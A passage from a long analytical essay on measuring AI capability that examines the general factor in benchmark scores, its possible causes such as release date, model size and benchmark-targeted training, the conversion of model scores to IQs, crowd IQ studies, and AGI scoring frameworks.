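Sharma and colleagues found that the exam measured the strongest models least precisely. So scores can show a large general factor across weak and strong models even when the rankings of the strongest models, which buyers most often need, are very uncertain.

### Why a larger share doesn't mean more general intelligence

The first component accounts for 66 to 90 percent of the variance in models' scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in people. This share describes how test takers differ, not how able they are, so the higher share in models does not show that their intelligence is more general. If every model gained 20 percentage points on every test, the share would not change.

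The share of variation that the first component accounts for also depends on how varied the test takers are. If five tests correlate 0.4 with one another among ten-year-olds, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5, or 52 percent, of the variation. If a researcher instead tests children aged 6 to 16 together, and age differences add twice as much variance to each test as there is within one age group, the correlations rise to (0.4 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 0.8. The share then rises to 84 percent, even though no child's abilities have become more general. Test publishers avoid this by comparing people within an age band. Most samples of models resemble the mixed-age group, since they combine models from several years.

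Measurement error also matters. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because their median length was 300 items. They estimate the reliability of the Wechsler subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, because people get tired and can't answer thousands of questions.

The human batteries are also broader, since they include pictures, memory and speed, whereas most benchmarks for models consist of text. A fairer comparison is with the verbal Wechsler subtests, which correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60. Dividing the middle of that range by a reliability of 0.78 corrects for measurement error and gives a correlation of about 0.74. With the test manual's reliability of 0.88, it would be about 0.65. Correcting the models' 0.73 for measurement error gives 0.75. So the difference between people and models in this study may have little or nothing to do with how general their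 abilities are.

### Five possible causes

Several causes could produce the factor together, but each makes a different prediction if it is the only one.

| If the only cause were | The correlations between benchmarks should |
|---|---|
| Release date | Vanish among models released at the same time |
| Model size | Vanish among models of the same size |
| Differences in training text | Be highest between benchmarks on similar subjects |
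| Training for known benchmarks | Vanish on tests that developers did not expect |
| A common ability | Survive all these comparisons |

### Release date

Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent in a three-factor solution.

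Time therefore explains part of the factor but not all of it. Later models are better because of more computation, better data and better training methods, not because of the date itself. Adjusting for date therefore also removes real progress, just as adjusting for age would remove real growth in children's reasoning.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the next six months, and 64 percent among four from September 2024 onwards. The last figure is almost uninformative, because when Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component reached 64 percent in about one shuffle in 20, and it would do so more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that four models can't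 confirm a second factor.

The earlier fall is weak evidence too. The first of those periods was about twice as long as the second, so its models probably differed more in overall level, as children of mixed ages do. Models were also approaching full marks on the easier benchmarks, which leaves less variation in scores to correlate.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain one capability at the expense of another, but the negative correlations behind this conclusion follow mostly from the arithmetic. After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When the loadings are nearly equal, as they were here, subtracting the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on others, so the correlations among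 five tests will average about −1/4 whatever the models are like. When Krakauer adjusted only for release date, all ten correlations were positive.

### Model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that tests skills such as spotting sarcasm and following logical arguments.

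For a single model, the ordinary factor model is

x = Lf + e

where x contains its 19 scores, f its unobserved abilities, L the loadings and e everything else. Nothing in the equation refers to the model's size. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds a second equation:

f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly each ability depends on size, and u is how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. If w is 0.5 for an ability, a model with 70 billion parameters should be 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, units higher on it than one with 7 billion. Kearns fitted five abilities.

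Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Apart from a rescaling for each task, a score of x becomes ln((x − c) / (1 − x)), where c is the score expected from guessing. On a task with two options, going from 70 to 75 percent then counts as a gain of 0.41, and going from 90 to 95 percent as a gain of 0.81.

When the analysis used raw scores and left out model size, the largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. Size explained 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor. In the structured model, the three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that including size showed the dominant factor to be illusory.

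But Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size, and the three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor was already gone before Kearns added size, so the transformation must have removed it.

The measures of fit are mixed. For the transformed scores, adding size slightly worsened the comparative fit index, from 0.984 to 0.978, but improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of estimated quantities, from 222,038 to 218,743. That improvement shows that size helps to predict scores, as almost everyone already accepts, but it doesn't show that the factor is only size.

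Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, worked out how they related to the missing task in the weaker 80 percent of language models, and used this to predict the scores of the top 20 percent. The rival method, from Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), uses principal components as measures of capability. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the rival, and had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70 percent of the difference.

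Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56, about three times as large, so scores on other tasks evidently contain a lot of information that a parameter count doesn't.

The correlations lead to the same conclusion. If size were the only thing two tasks had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their correlations with size. Size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variation on each task. Even two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at only 0.52, but the average across all pairs was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48. On 19 tasks, that would give a first component that explains roughly 51 percent of the variation, in the middle of the human range.

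A parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, however, since a small model trained on more text can beat a larger one. Training computation reflects both model size and the amount of training text. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), only the first dimension rose clearly with computation. Scale may explain more of the factor than Kearns's figures suggest, although Zhu found that computation added little after removing the effect of release date.

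Even if the general factor correlated perfectly with model size, it could still be an ability rather than just a proxy for size, because larger models might score higher by reasoning better. Kearns's second equation allows for this, since size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores.

But scale could also produce the factor without any general ability if larger models have learned a greater number of unrelated skills, much as in Thomson's sampling model. The factor would then measure how much a model has learned, which is close to what Ilić and Gignac mean by achievement.

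### Training text and training for benchmarks

Krakauer mentions that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might make their scores correlate. But a factor describes differences between models, so text that every model has learned equally well can't produce the correlation. The differences must come from how much text each developer used, how well they chose it, or how much the model learned from it.

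If these differences were the whole cause, benchmarks on similar subjects should correlate most. In Ilić and Gignac's data, three sets of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, while HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, correlated only 0.37 to 0.61 with the mathematics tests. These correlations fit that explanation, but they would also fit a set of broad abilities under a general one.

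Developers can also choose pretraining data to match benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks a sample of documents by how close they are to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to apply the ranking to the full collection. A developer who did this for many benchmarks would probably raise scores on all of them.

Such training can create a general factor among unrelated benchmarks. Suppose five benchmarks are uncorrelated, and half of the developers then train for all five and gain two standard deviations on each. Any two benchmarks will now correlate at 0.5, and the first component will account for 60 percent of the variation. If each developer trained for a different benchmark instead, the correlations would be weaker or even negative.

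None of the studies measured how much each developer had trained for the benchmarks, so nobody knows how much of the factor comes from that training. The best available check is whether the factor extends to unfamiliar tests.

### Tests outside the usual benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models' average scores across 11 standard benchmarks with their results on three tests from psychology: the matrices, the box test and a card-sorting test. In the card-sorting test, the taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row, so the taker has to use the feedback to notice the change and find the new rule.

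The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated 0.86 with their benchmark averages. With ten models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably substantial. This counts against the idea that the factor comes only from training for well-known benchmarks, though developers may have trained on similar puzzles too.

Scores on the picture matrices did not follow the pattern. They correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although the interval is very wide, from about −0.57 to 0.68. If the correlation stays low in a larger sample, models will differ from people in an important way, because a model's score on picture matrices couldn't stand in for a long battery as Anna's can. Reading pictures may be a separate skill in these models. Their picture-matrix scores correlated 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles, but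 only six models had both.

The researchers also checked whether the test versions that were hard for people were hard for models. The median rank correlation between two people's results was 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations with people (0.72 and 0.79), while those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. A general factor can therefore rank models consistently even when what is hard for most of them differs from what is hard for people.

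### What would show a common ability

The correlations that remain after adjusting for date or size could reflect a common ability. But these studies mostly adjusted for one cause at a time, and the remaining correlations could also come from better data or more training aimed at benchmarks.

An experiment would be more convincing than further adjustments. Researchers could train two sets of models of the same size on the same text, then give one set extra practice at a single kind of problem, such as proofs in geometry. If the practice improved a general ability, those models should also get better at unrelated problems, such as finding faults in a legal argument. If it only added separate skills, they should improve only at geometry and similar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on near copies carried over from one programming test to another but not from short stories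 to detective puzzles. Neither result shows gains across very different subjects.

Until such experiments exist, "general achievement" seems a safer name for the factor than "general intelligence". It fits the link with scale and the broad rise in scores without implying that one ability explains them. A buyer can still use the factor to guess how a model will do on another text benchmark of a familiar kind. The guess is much riskier for tasks that involve pictures or differ greatly from the benchmarks used to derive the factor.

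## Converting a score to an IQ

Factor studies compare models with one another, but most readers want to know how a model compares with people. An IQ seems to show this. To give a model an IQ, someone has to look up its raw score in a table built from people's scores.

### From right answers to a norm table

The formula used for Anna, 100 + 15z, works if raw scores already follow a bell curve. Often they don't, so publishers use ranks instead. For each raw score, they find the share of an age group that scored lower, then assign the IQ that has the same share below it on a bell curve. *The collective intelligence of random small crowds* (Vercammen, Ji and Burgman, 2019) gives an example from Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a 60-item test much like Anna's. An 18-year-old with 56 right answers is at the 75th percentile for her age. Since 75 percent of people have IQs below 110, her IQ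 is 110.

The same raw score can correspond to a very different IQ on another version of the test. *Crowd IQ* (Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues, 2012) used the answers of 138 British teenagers to a version with some harder items. The teenagers averaged 36 right out of 60, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a score of 56 would have been more than three standard deviations above their average.

### Three scores of 136

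An IQ of 136 is 36 / 15 = 2.4 standard deviations above the average. About 99.2 percent of people score lower, and about one in 120 scores higher. OpenAI's o3 got 136 on Mensa Norway's public test in April 2025, and GPT-5.6 got it on Tracking AI's private one in July 2026. (The figure of 98 percent in CryptoSlate's headline about o3 would fit an IQ of 131.)

If the norms are sound, each result means that the model got as many items right as a person at the 99th percentile. This interpretation is valid for any test taker because it only compares the number of right answers.

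We could infer more from a person's score. In the earlier example, matrix and vocabulary scores correlated at 0.56. Someone with 136 on matrices is 2.4 standard deviations above average, so we would expect them to be 0.56 × 2.4 = 1.3 standard deviations above average in vocabulary, an IQ of about 120. We would also expect a slightly lower matrix score next time, because people with very high scores have usually had some luck. With a reliability of 0.90, the best estimate of the person's long-run average is 100 + 0.90 × 36, or about 132.

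Neither calculation applies to a model. The 0.56 describes how people differ. The second calculation moves the score towards the average of the taker's population, and it's unclear whether a model's population should be people, current models or models from the same company.

A third 136 had no norm group. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes investor Ryan Shea's website, which gave GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136 in May 2026. The site converts scores on 12 benchmarks into IQs using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages them across four kinds of reasoning: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic. It shows the shape of the curves but doesn't publish the exact conversions. Since the curves don't come from a sample of people who took all 12 benchmarks, this 136 doesn't mean that 99 percent of people would score lower.

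Averaging the four IQs would be a mistake even for people. Suppose people's IQs in the four areas correlate at 0.5. The average of the four then has a standard deviation of 15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4), or about 11.9, because few people are far above average in everything. Someone with 136 in all four areas is therefore 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, so their overall IQ should be about 146. Test publishers avoid this by making a separate norm table for the total.

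### Ceilings, short tests and extreme scores

The 18-year-old who answered 56 of the 60 items correctly was only at the 75th percentile. That leaves four items to separate everyone in the top quarter of her age group, so the test gives little information about which of them reasons best.

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles, a 25-minute limit and a scale from only 85 to 145. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* offers the same practice test "for entertainment purposes only". In *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post from March 2024, 13 right answers give an IQ of 85. If 35 right answers give 145, the additional 22 right answers add 60 points, or about 2.7 points each.

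A model that could solve 90 percent of all such puzzles would get 31 or 32 of 35 right on average, for an IQ of about 136. But its score also depends on which 35 puzzles are on the test. This variation has a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 1.8 items, which is almost 5 IQ points. The same model could score anywhere from about 126 to the maximum of 145 on another set of 35, though the range would be narrower if both sets had the same mix of easy and hard puzzles. CryptoSlate reports that o3's 136 was an average of seven runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but not the effect of the choice of puzzles, because every run used the same ones.

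A perfect score shows only that the taker is at or above the top of the scale, which is 145 on Mensa Norway's test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives a score five points above that maximum, so it must come from a conversion other than Mensa Norway's own. VentureBeat mentions a ranking, also based on Tracking AI, that puts the same model at 145.

Very high IQs are uncertain for people too, because so few people in a norm group score that high. Among 1,000 people, we would expect about eight above 136, one or two above 145 and probably none above 150. A publisher who prints an IQ of 150 in the table has usually extended a curve beyond the data. Harder items would raise the ceiling but would require a much larger norm group, because hardly anyone in a thousand would solve them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models also reach new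 ceilings quickly, with tests meant to be challenging for years "saturated in months".

One way to assign very high IQs without a norm group is to count how many people have matched an achievement. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, an online post, does this for mathematics. Six Americans a year make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of about 4.1 million born each year. That is one in 680,000, which matches an IQ of 170. But a team has six places whatever the size of the country, so in a country with a hundredth of the births, a place would match an IQ of only 154. Most people also never train for the contest, so the count reflects interest and schooling as well as ability.

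### Five people who vote

A group can gain many IQ points without anyone in it becoming abler. Suppose five people each solve 70 percent of the items on a 36-item test, make their mistakes independently, and settle every item by majority vote. The group is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The average score rises from 25.2 for one person to 30.1 for a group of five. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5, the gain of 4.9 items equals about 15 IQ points. A norm table for individuals would therefore assign an IQ of about 115 to a group of five people of average ability.

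The gain shrinks when members make the same mistakes. If all five always give the same answer on half the items, voting can help only on the other half, and the gain drops to about 7 points.

People also tend to find the same items hard. Suppose each person solves 95 percent of the 18 easy items and 45 percent of the 18 hard ones, which still averages 70 percent. If everyone who misses a hard item picks the same wrong option, the vote is right on 99.9 percent of the easy items but only 41 percent of the hard ones. The group scores 25.3, so it gains almost nothing over one person.

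But if the wrong answers are spread evenly over seven other options, the right answer can often win with only two votes. With ties broken at random, the group gets 69 percent of the hard items right and scores 30.4, a gain of about 16 IQ points. The members' ability is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how tempting the test writer made one of the wrong options.

### Crowd IQ studies

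Bachrach and colleagues drew random crowds from the 138 teenagers without having the members meet. They took each crowd's most common answer to each item and scored those answers with the test's ordinary norms. The crowd's IQ rose to about 115 with 14 people and then levelled off. In large crowds of mixed ability, the best member usually scored higher than the crowd. When all the members had IQs between 95 and 105, the crowd clearly outscored its best member. When they all had IQs between 80 and 90, very large crowds scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because more members chose the same wrong answer than the right one.

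*Crowd IQ* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012), a second paper with the same main title, reported much higher figures. The researchers posted 36 Raven's items as separate paid jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 175 American workers answered about four items each. Taking the most common of 12 answers to each item gave the crowd an IQ of 145. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft Research, so they weren't promoting their employer's product by using Amazon's marketplace.

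The score was already 122 with one worker per item, so pooling answers by vote added only 23 of the 45 points above average. That 122 isn't a typical worker's IQ, because different people answered different items and, unlike the norm group, they could decline an item after seeing it. When the researchers warned workers that wrong answers would damage their reputation on the site, the score with one worker per item rose from 119 to 138, almost as much as voting added.

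Vercammen and colleagues repeated the study with 221 workers and all 60 items of the ordinary Raven's test. One answer per item gave a roughly average IQ, and pooling six gave about 115. In the original study, by Kosinski and colleagues, five answers gave about 136. The replication confirms that pooling helps, but a crowd IQ means little without the details of the procedure. Kosinski and colleagues left out the two easiest sets of items and gave full marks for them, whereas some workers in the replication got easy items wrong. The ordinary test also has a lower ceiling. Vercammen and colleagues regard the comparison with published norms as tentative. Among the 50 workers who answered every item, the group's IQ was never higher than its best member's.

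These studies are good evidence that pooling answers improves performance on matrices. They don't show that a crowd with an IQ of 145 would do other work as well as a person with that IQ. Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that very few studies have tested whether a crowd's IQ score predicts its results on other tasks. (Research on the c factor is about that question, but it needs scores on many tasks.)

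### Norms from groups or from models

A group's score means more when the norm group also consists of groups. In the voting example, the average group of five scores 30.1, so a group with 30 right answers would get an IQ of about 100 instead of 115. This is the right scale for choosing between teams. However, norming 200 groups of five requires 1,000 people, and the resulting norm table applies only to groups of that size that reach decisions in the same way.

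Norms from models suit a buyer who is choosing between current models. They cost little because the tester doesn't have to recruit people, but they go out of date quickly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a population of models a "very volatile" reference point. If models average 20 right answers with a standard deviation of 5, a model with 25 gets an IQ of 115. If the average rises to 25 a year later, the same model gets 100.

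A scale with a fixed reference point avoids this drift. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists GPT-5 at exactly 150.00 with no margin of error, presumably because GPT-5 anchors the scale, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.48. Such a scale is useful for tracking progress, but its scores are easy to mistake for IQs, and a score of 150 does not indicate how many people could match GPT-5.

### Percentages and a matched human sample

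The simplest way to compare a model with people is to give both the same items under the same conditions and report the percentage each got right. If a model gets 90 percent and 100 adults average 65, we know the model did better on those items than the adults did on average, without having to assume that scores follow a bell curve. This is usually the best choice for a single comparison.

The main drawback is having to recruit a new human sample for every new benchmark. The result also depends heavily on who is in the sample. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students or online workers, and then call the result "human level".

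Shorter tests would make this cheaper. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) used the answers of 591 models to shorten three benchmarks to about 60 items each, few enough for a person to finish. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 across models, but reliability could be lower among people, whose scores may vary less.

### Item-response scales

Item response theory, which puts takers and items on one scale, is the better choice when takers have answered different items. It needs many answers to each item, and it would mislead on a test like the chemistry one, where students and chatbots did poorly on different items. It also doesn't remove ceilings. In its simplest version, a taker who gets everything right has no finite ability estimate, because ln(p / (1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

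Romero and colleagues propose a related scale on which an item's level is L = −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could solve it. With base-10 logarithms, an item that one person in 10 can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in 100 can solve is at level 2. A model that reliably solves level-2 reasoning items can then do something that only 1 percent of humanity can, whichever benchmark the items came from.

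Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers therefore gave language models a description of the people who took each test and the share who succeeded, and asked the models to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. They checked the method by having models estimate a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning items, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's unadjusted results were off by about 7.

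The method worked less well on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Its estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of items worse. Estimating results for the whole world requires more extrapolation than either check did. The scale could eventually suit broad comparisons across many benchmarks, but for now a tester who needs to know how people would do on an item should ask some people to try it.

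None of the scales based on people can separate test takers who solve every item that people can solve. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, another online post, suggests having the takers write questions for one another and rewarding them for questions that separate the more able from the less able. This could rank very strong models, but only against the other participants, so it would not measure how far they are above people.

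## What test scores can support in claims about AI capability

Public claims about AI often draw conclusions about people's jobs from test scores. For example, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI has implied that ChatGPT outperforms knowledge workers most of the time. OpenAI's evidence is GDPval, its own benchmark, which compares ChatGPT's work with samples of professionals' work.

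GDPval's tasks come from real jobs, so it tests the claim about outperforming workers much more directly than a matrix test would. But it has only 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*). If judges prefer ChatGPT's work on 18 of the 30 tasks in one occupation, its success rate on new tasks of the same kind could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. The claim also covers parts of the job that a set task leaves out, such as finding out what a client wants.

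### An AGI score based on human abilities

Other claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To make the term measurable, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined an AGI as an AI that is at least as capable as a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities. They divided these abilities into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and gave each domain 10 points out of 100.

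| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from pictures and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all, so a third of the apparent progress towards AGI came from new kinds of input and output.

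The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so 57 percent is not a current figure. The reasoning score of 7, for instance, is from 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

GPT-5's total of 57 percent is the share of points that graders awarded it for a list of tasks. It isn't a percentile, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 did better than 57 percent of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They reserve 100 percent for mastery of everything on the list, so a typical graduate would presumably score lower than that.

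The weights also affect the result. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. Without pictures, sound and speed, GPT-5 would have 44 of 70 points, or 63 percent. They also compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts. One way to apply that idea is to use the lowest of the ten scores as the total. Both models would then get zero, because neither could store long-term memories.

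Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores with the total. They also state that the score doesn't directly predict automation, so a headline that forecasts job losses from it goes beyond their claims.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework that would avoid some of these problems. It also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these faculties. Speed isn't one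 of the ten, because it depends partly on hardware.

Under the framework, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The AI's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed, and these results would not be combined into a total. The tests should be secret, and an independent party should check both the tests and the results.

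This would provide a proper norm group, which earlier efforts lacked, but the paper's only profiles are of three imaginary systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March, along with a contest to build the tests, hosted on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

Percentiles for ten faculties can also mislead, because most people are above the median in some faculties and below it in others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but not necessarily for all ten together. If people's scores on the ten faculties all correlate at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore only about one person in 11 on all ten, and about the same share would outscore it on all ten.

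### Whether human categories fit a machine

Both frameworks divide a machine's abilities the way psychologists divide a person's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that decades of research on people can't show that adapted tests measure the same property in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose their own weights and adapt the tests, so the research behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model doesn't validate those choices.

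GPT-5's auditory processing results support the objection. The model got all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes hearing whether two invented words rhyme. A person who could transcribe a lecture but couldn't hear a rhyme would be very unusual. In people, a few hearing tests can stand in for the others because those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. GPT-5 didn't show this pattern, so its overall score of 6 out of 10 is a poor guide to how it would do on an untested hearing task.

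Human categories may also separate abilities that go together in models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the models' rankings on one reasoning benchmark should resemble their rankings on other reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on knowledge benchmarks, but often they didn't. A single ability also predicted the models' answers to individual questions about as well as separate abilities did. However, the researchers didn't first remove the general factor in benchmark scores, and that factor could be hiding a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge.

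The objection matters less if the ten domains are only a checklist. Testing whether a machine can do everything an educated adult can do requires a list of those abilities, and human categories are a sensible way to organise it. The problem arises when a tester uses a few items from one category to predict performance on the rest of that category. A checklist of human abilities can also miss things that only machines can do. Burnell and colleagues consider it certain that AI systems will develop capabilities that don't fit their taxonomy, and they note that some systems can already perceive their surroundings with lasers.

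### Faults in the benchmarks

A framework's usefulness depends on the quality of its tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its items, marked the answers and justified its conclusions.

Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Even a suggestion by the researchers that their design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Just 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 32.4 percent included a comparison with people. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

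Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent measured something whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness". About 39 percent chose at least some of their items because they were easy to obtain. For example, Bean and colleagues warn that a score on AIME, which bans calculators and keeps the arithmetic simple, may not predict performance on problems with harder arithmetic.

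These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion that most benchmarks lack the kinds of evidence expected from publishers of human tests.

The way a benchmark is marked can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. Those marked by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure. In one analysis, sharing this kind of marking predicted similar rankings, but sharing a subject did not.

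### Whether scores predict real work

A vaguely defined benchmark could still be useful if its scores predicted something people care about. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) judges ability tests by this standard, using more than 100 tasks that were left out of the original estimates. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts job performance in people. Most studies of language models use scores on another test as the outcome to predict, instead of job performance.

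Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate professional work from their average on the other benchmarks. That average explained 77 percent of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.88, while release date and model scale alone explained 46 percent. However, the average used to predict each work benchmark included the other three, so this doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict those scores.

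Wan and colleagues used a language model to generate tasks for low-cost benchmarks in 43 of GDPval's occupations. For ten models, none newer than 2025, rankings on these benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.67 with rankings on GDPval. With ten models, a single correlation of that size has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over occupations reduces the uncertainty less than it might seem, because every correlation is calculated from the same ten models.

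*TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as assistants for office work. Its rankings correlated above 0.9 with those from two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.74 with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

The results are less encouraging for tests that resemble Anna's. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the coloured-grid puzzles of the first two ARC-AGI tests with people's votes and with practical tasks such as extracting information from text. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better in the votes or on the practical tasks. The evidence is a set of charts with a limited number of models, so it's hard to tell how weak the relationship is. But it is a reason not to assume that a matrix score predicts a model's usefulness just because academic tests do.

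*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) is a rare study that compares models' benchmark scores with an outcome outside any test. In it, 19 models predicted how real ventures would turn out before the results were known. Of the three benchmarks the researchers checked, only Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level test, significantly predicted which models would forecast best. When a model scored one standard deviation higher on it, the correlation between its forecasts and the real outcomes was about 0.15 higher.

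This evidence is useful but not very strong. Even if none of the three benchmarks were related to forecasting, there would be up to a 14 percent chance that at least one would look significant. Also, with 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so the other two benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of programming, may also predict forecasting to some extent.

These correlations can help a buyer choose between models, but they can't show that a model with an IQ of 136 will do a job as well as a person with that IQ. To test that, researchers would have to give people and models the same test and the same work, then check whether equal scores went with equally good work.

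### Theorems as evidence of ability

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. These proofs are much better evidence of mathematical ability than an IQ score because they can be checked, they don't depend on a norm group, and the systems can't have memorised them, since nobody had found them before.

But the proofs don't validate the IQ scores. More than 60 million people worldwide would have an IQ of 136 or more, and hardly any of them could solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Someone who interpreted a model's score of 136 as they would a person's would therefore have expected the model to fail. To validate the scores, researchers would need to show that models with higher IQ scores prove more theorems than models with lower scores, preferably among models released at about the same time.

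Critics who argued that an IQ score of 136 was poor evidence of reasoning are still right, because the proofs add no evidence that the test measures reasoning in models. But the proofs do show that critics who concluded that models couldn't reason at all were wrong, at least if reasoning means working out the answers to new problems.

The proofs also don't show how reliable a model is at other work. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and solves ten. That would be an extraordinary achievement in mathematics, because a single proof is valuable and people can discard the failures. The same 1 percent success rate would make a model useless for processing a company's invoices.

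### Believing a score too much or too little

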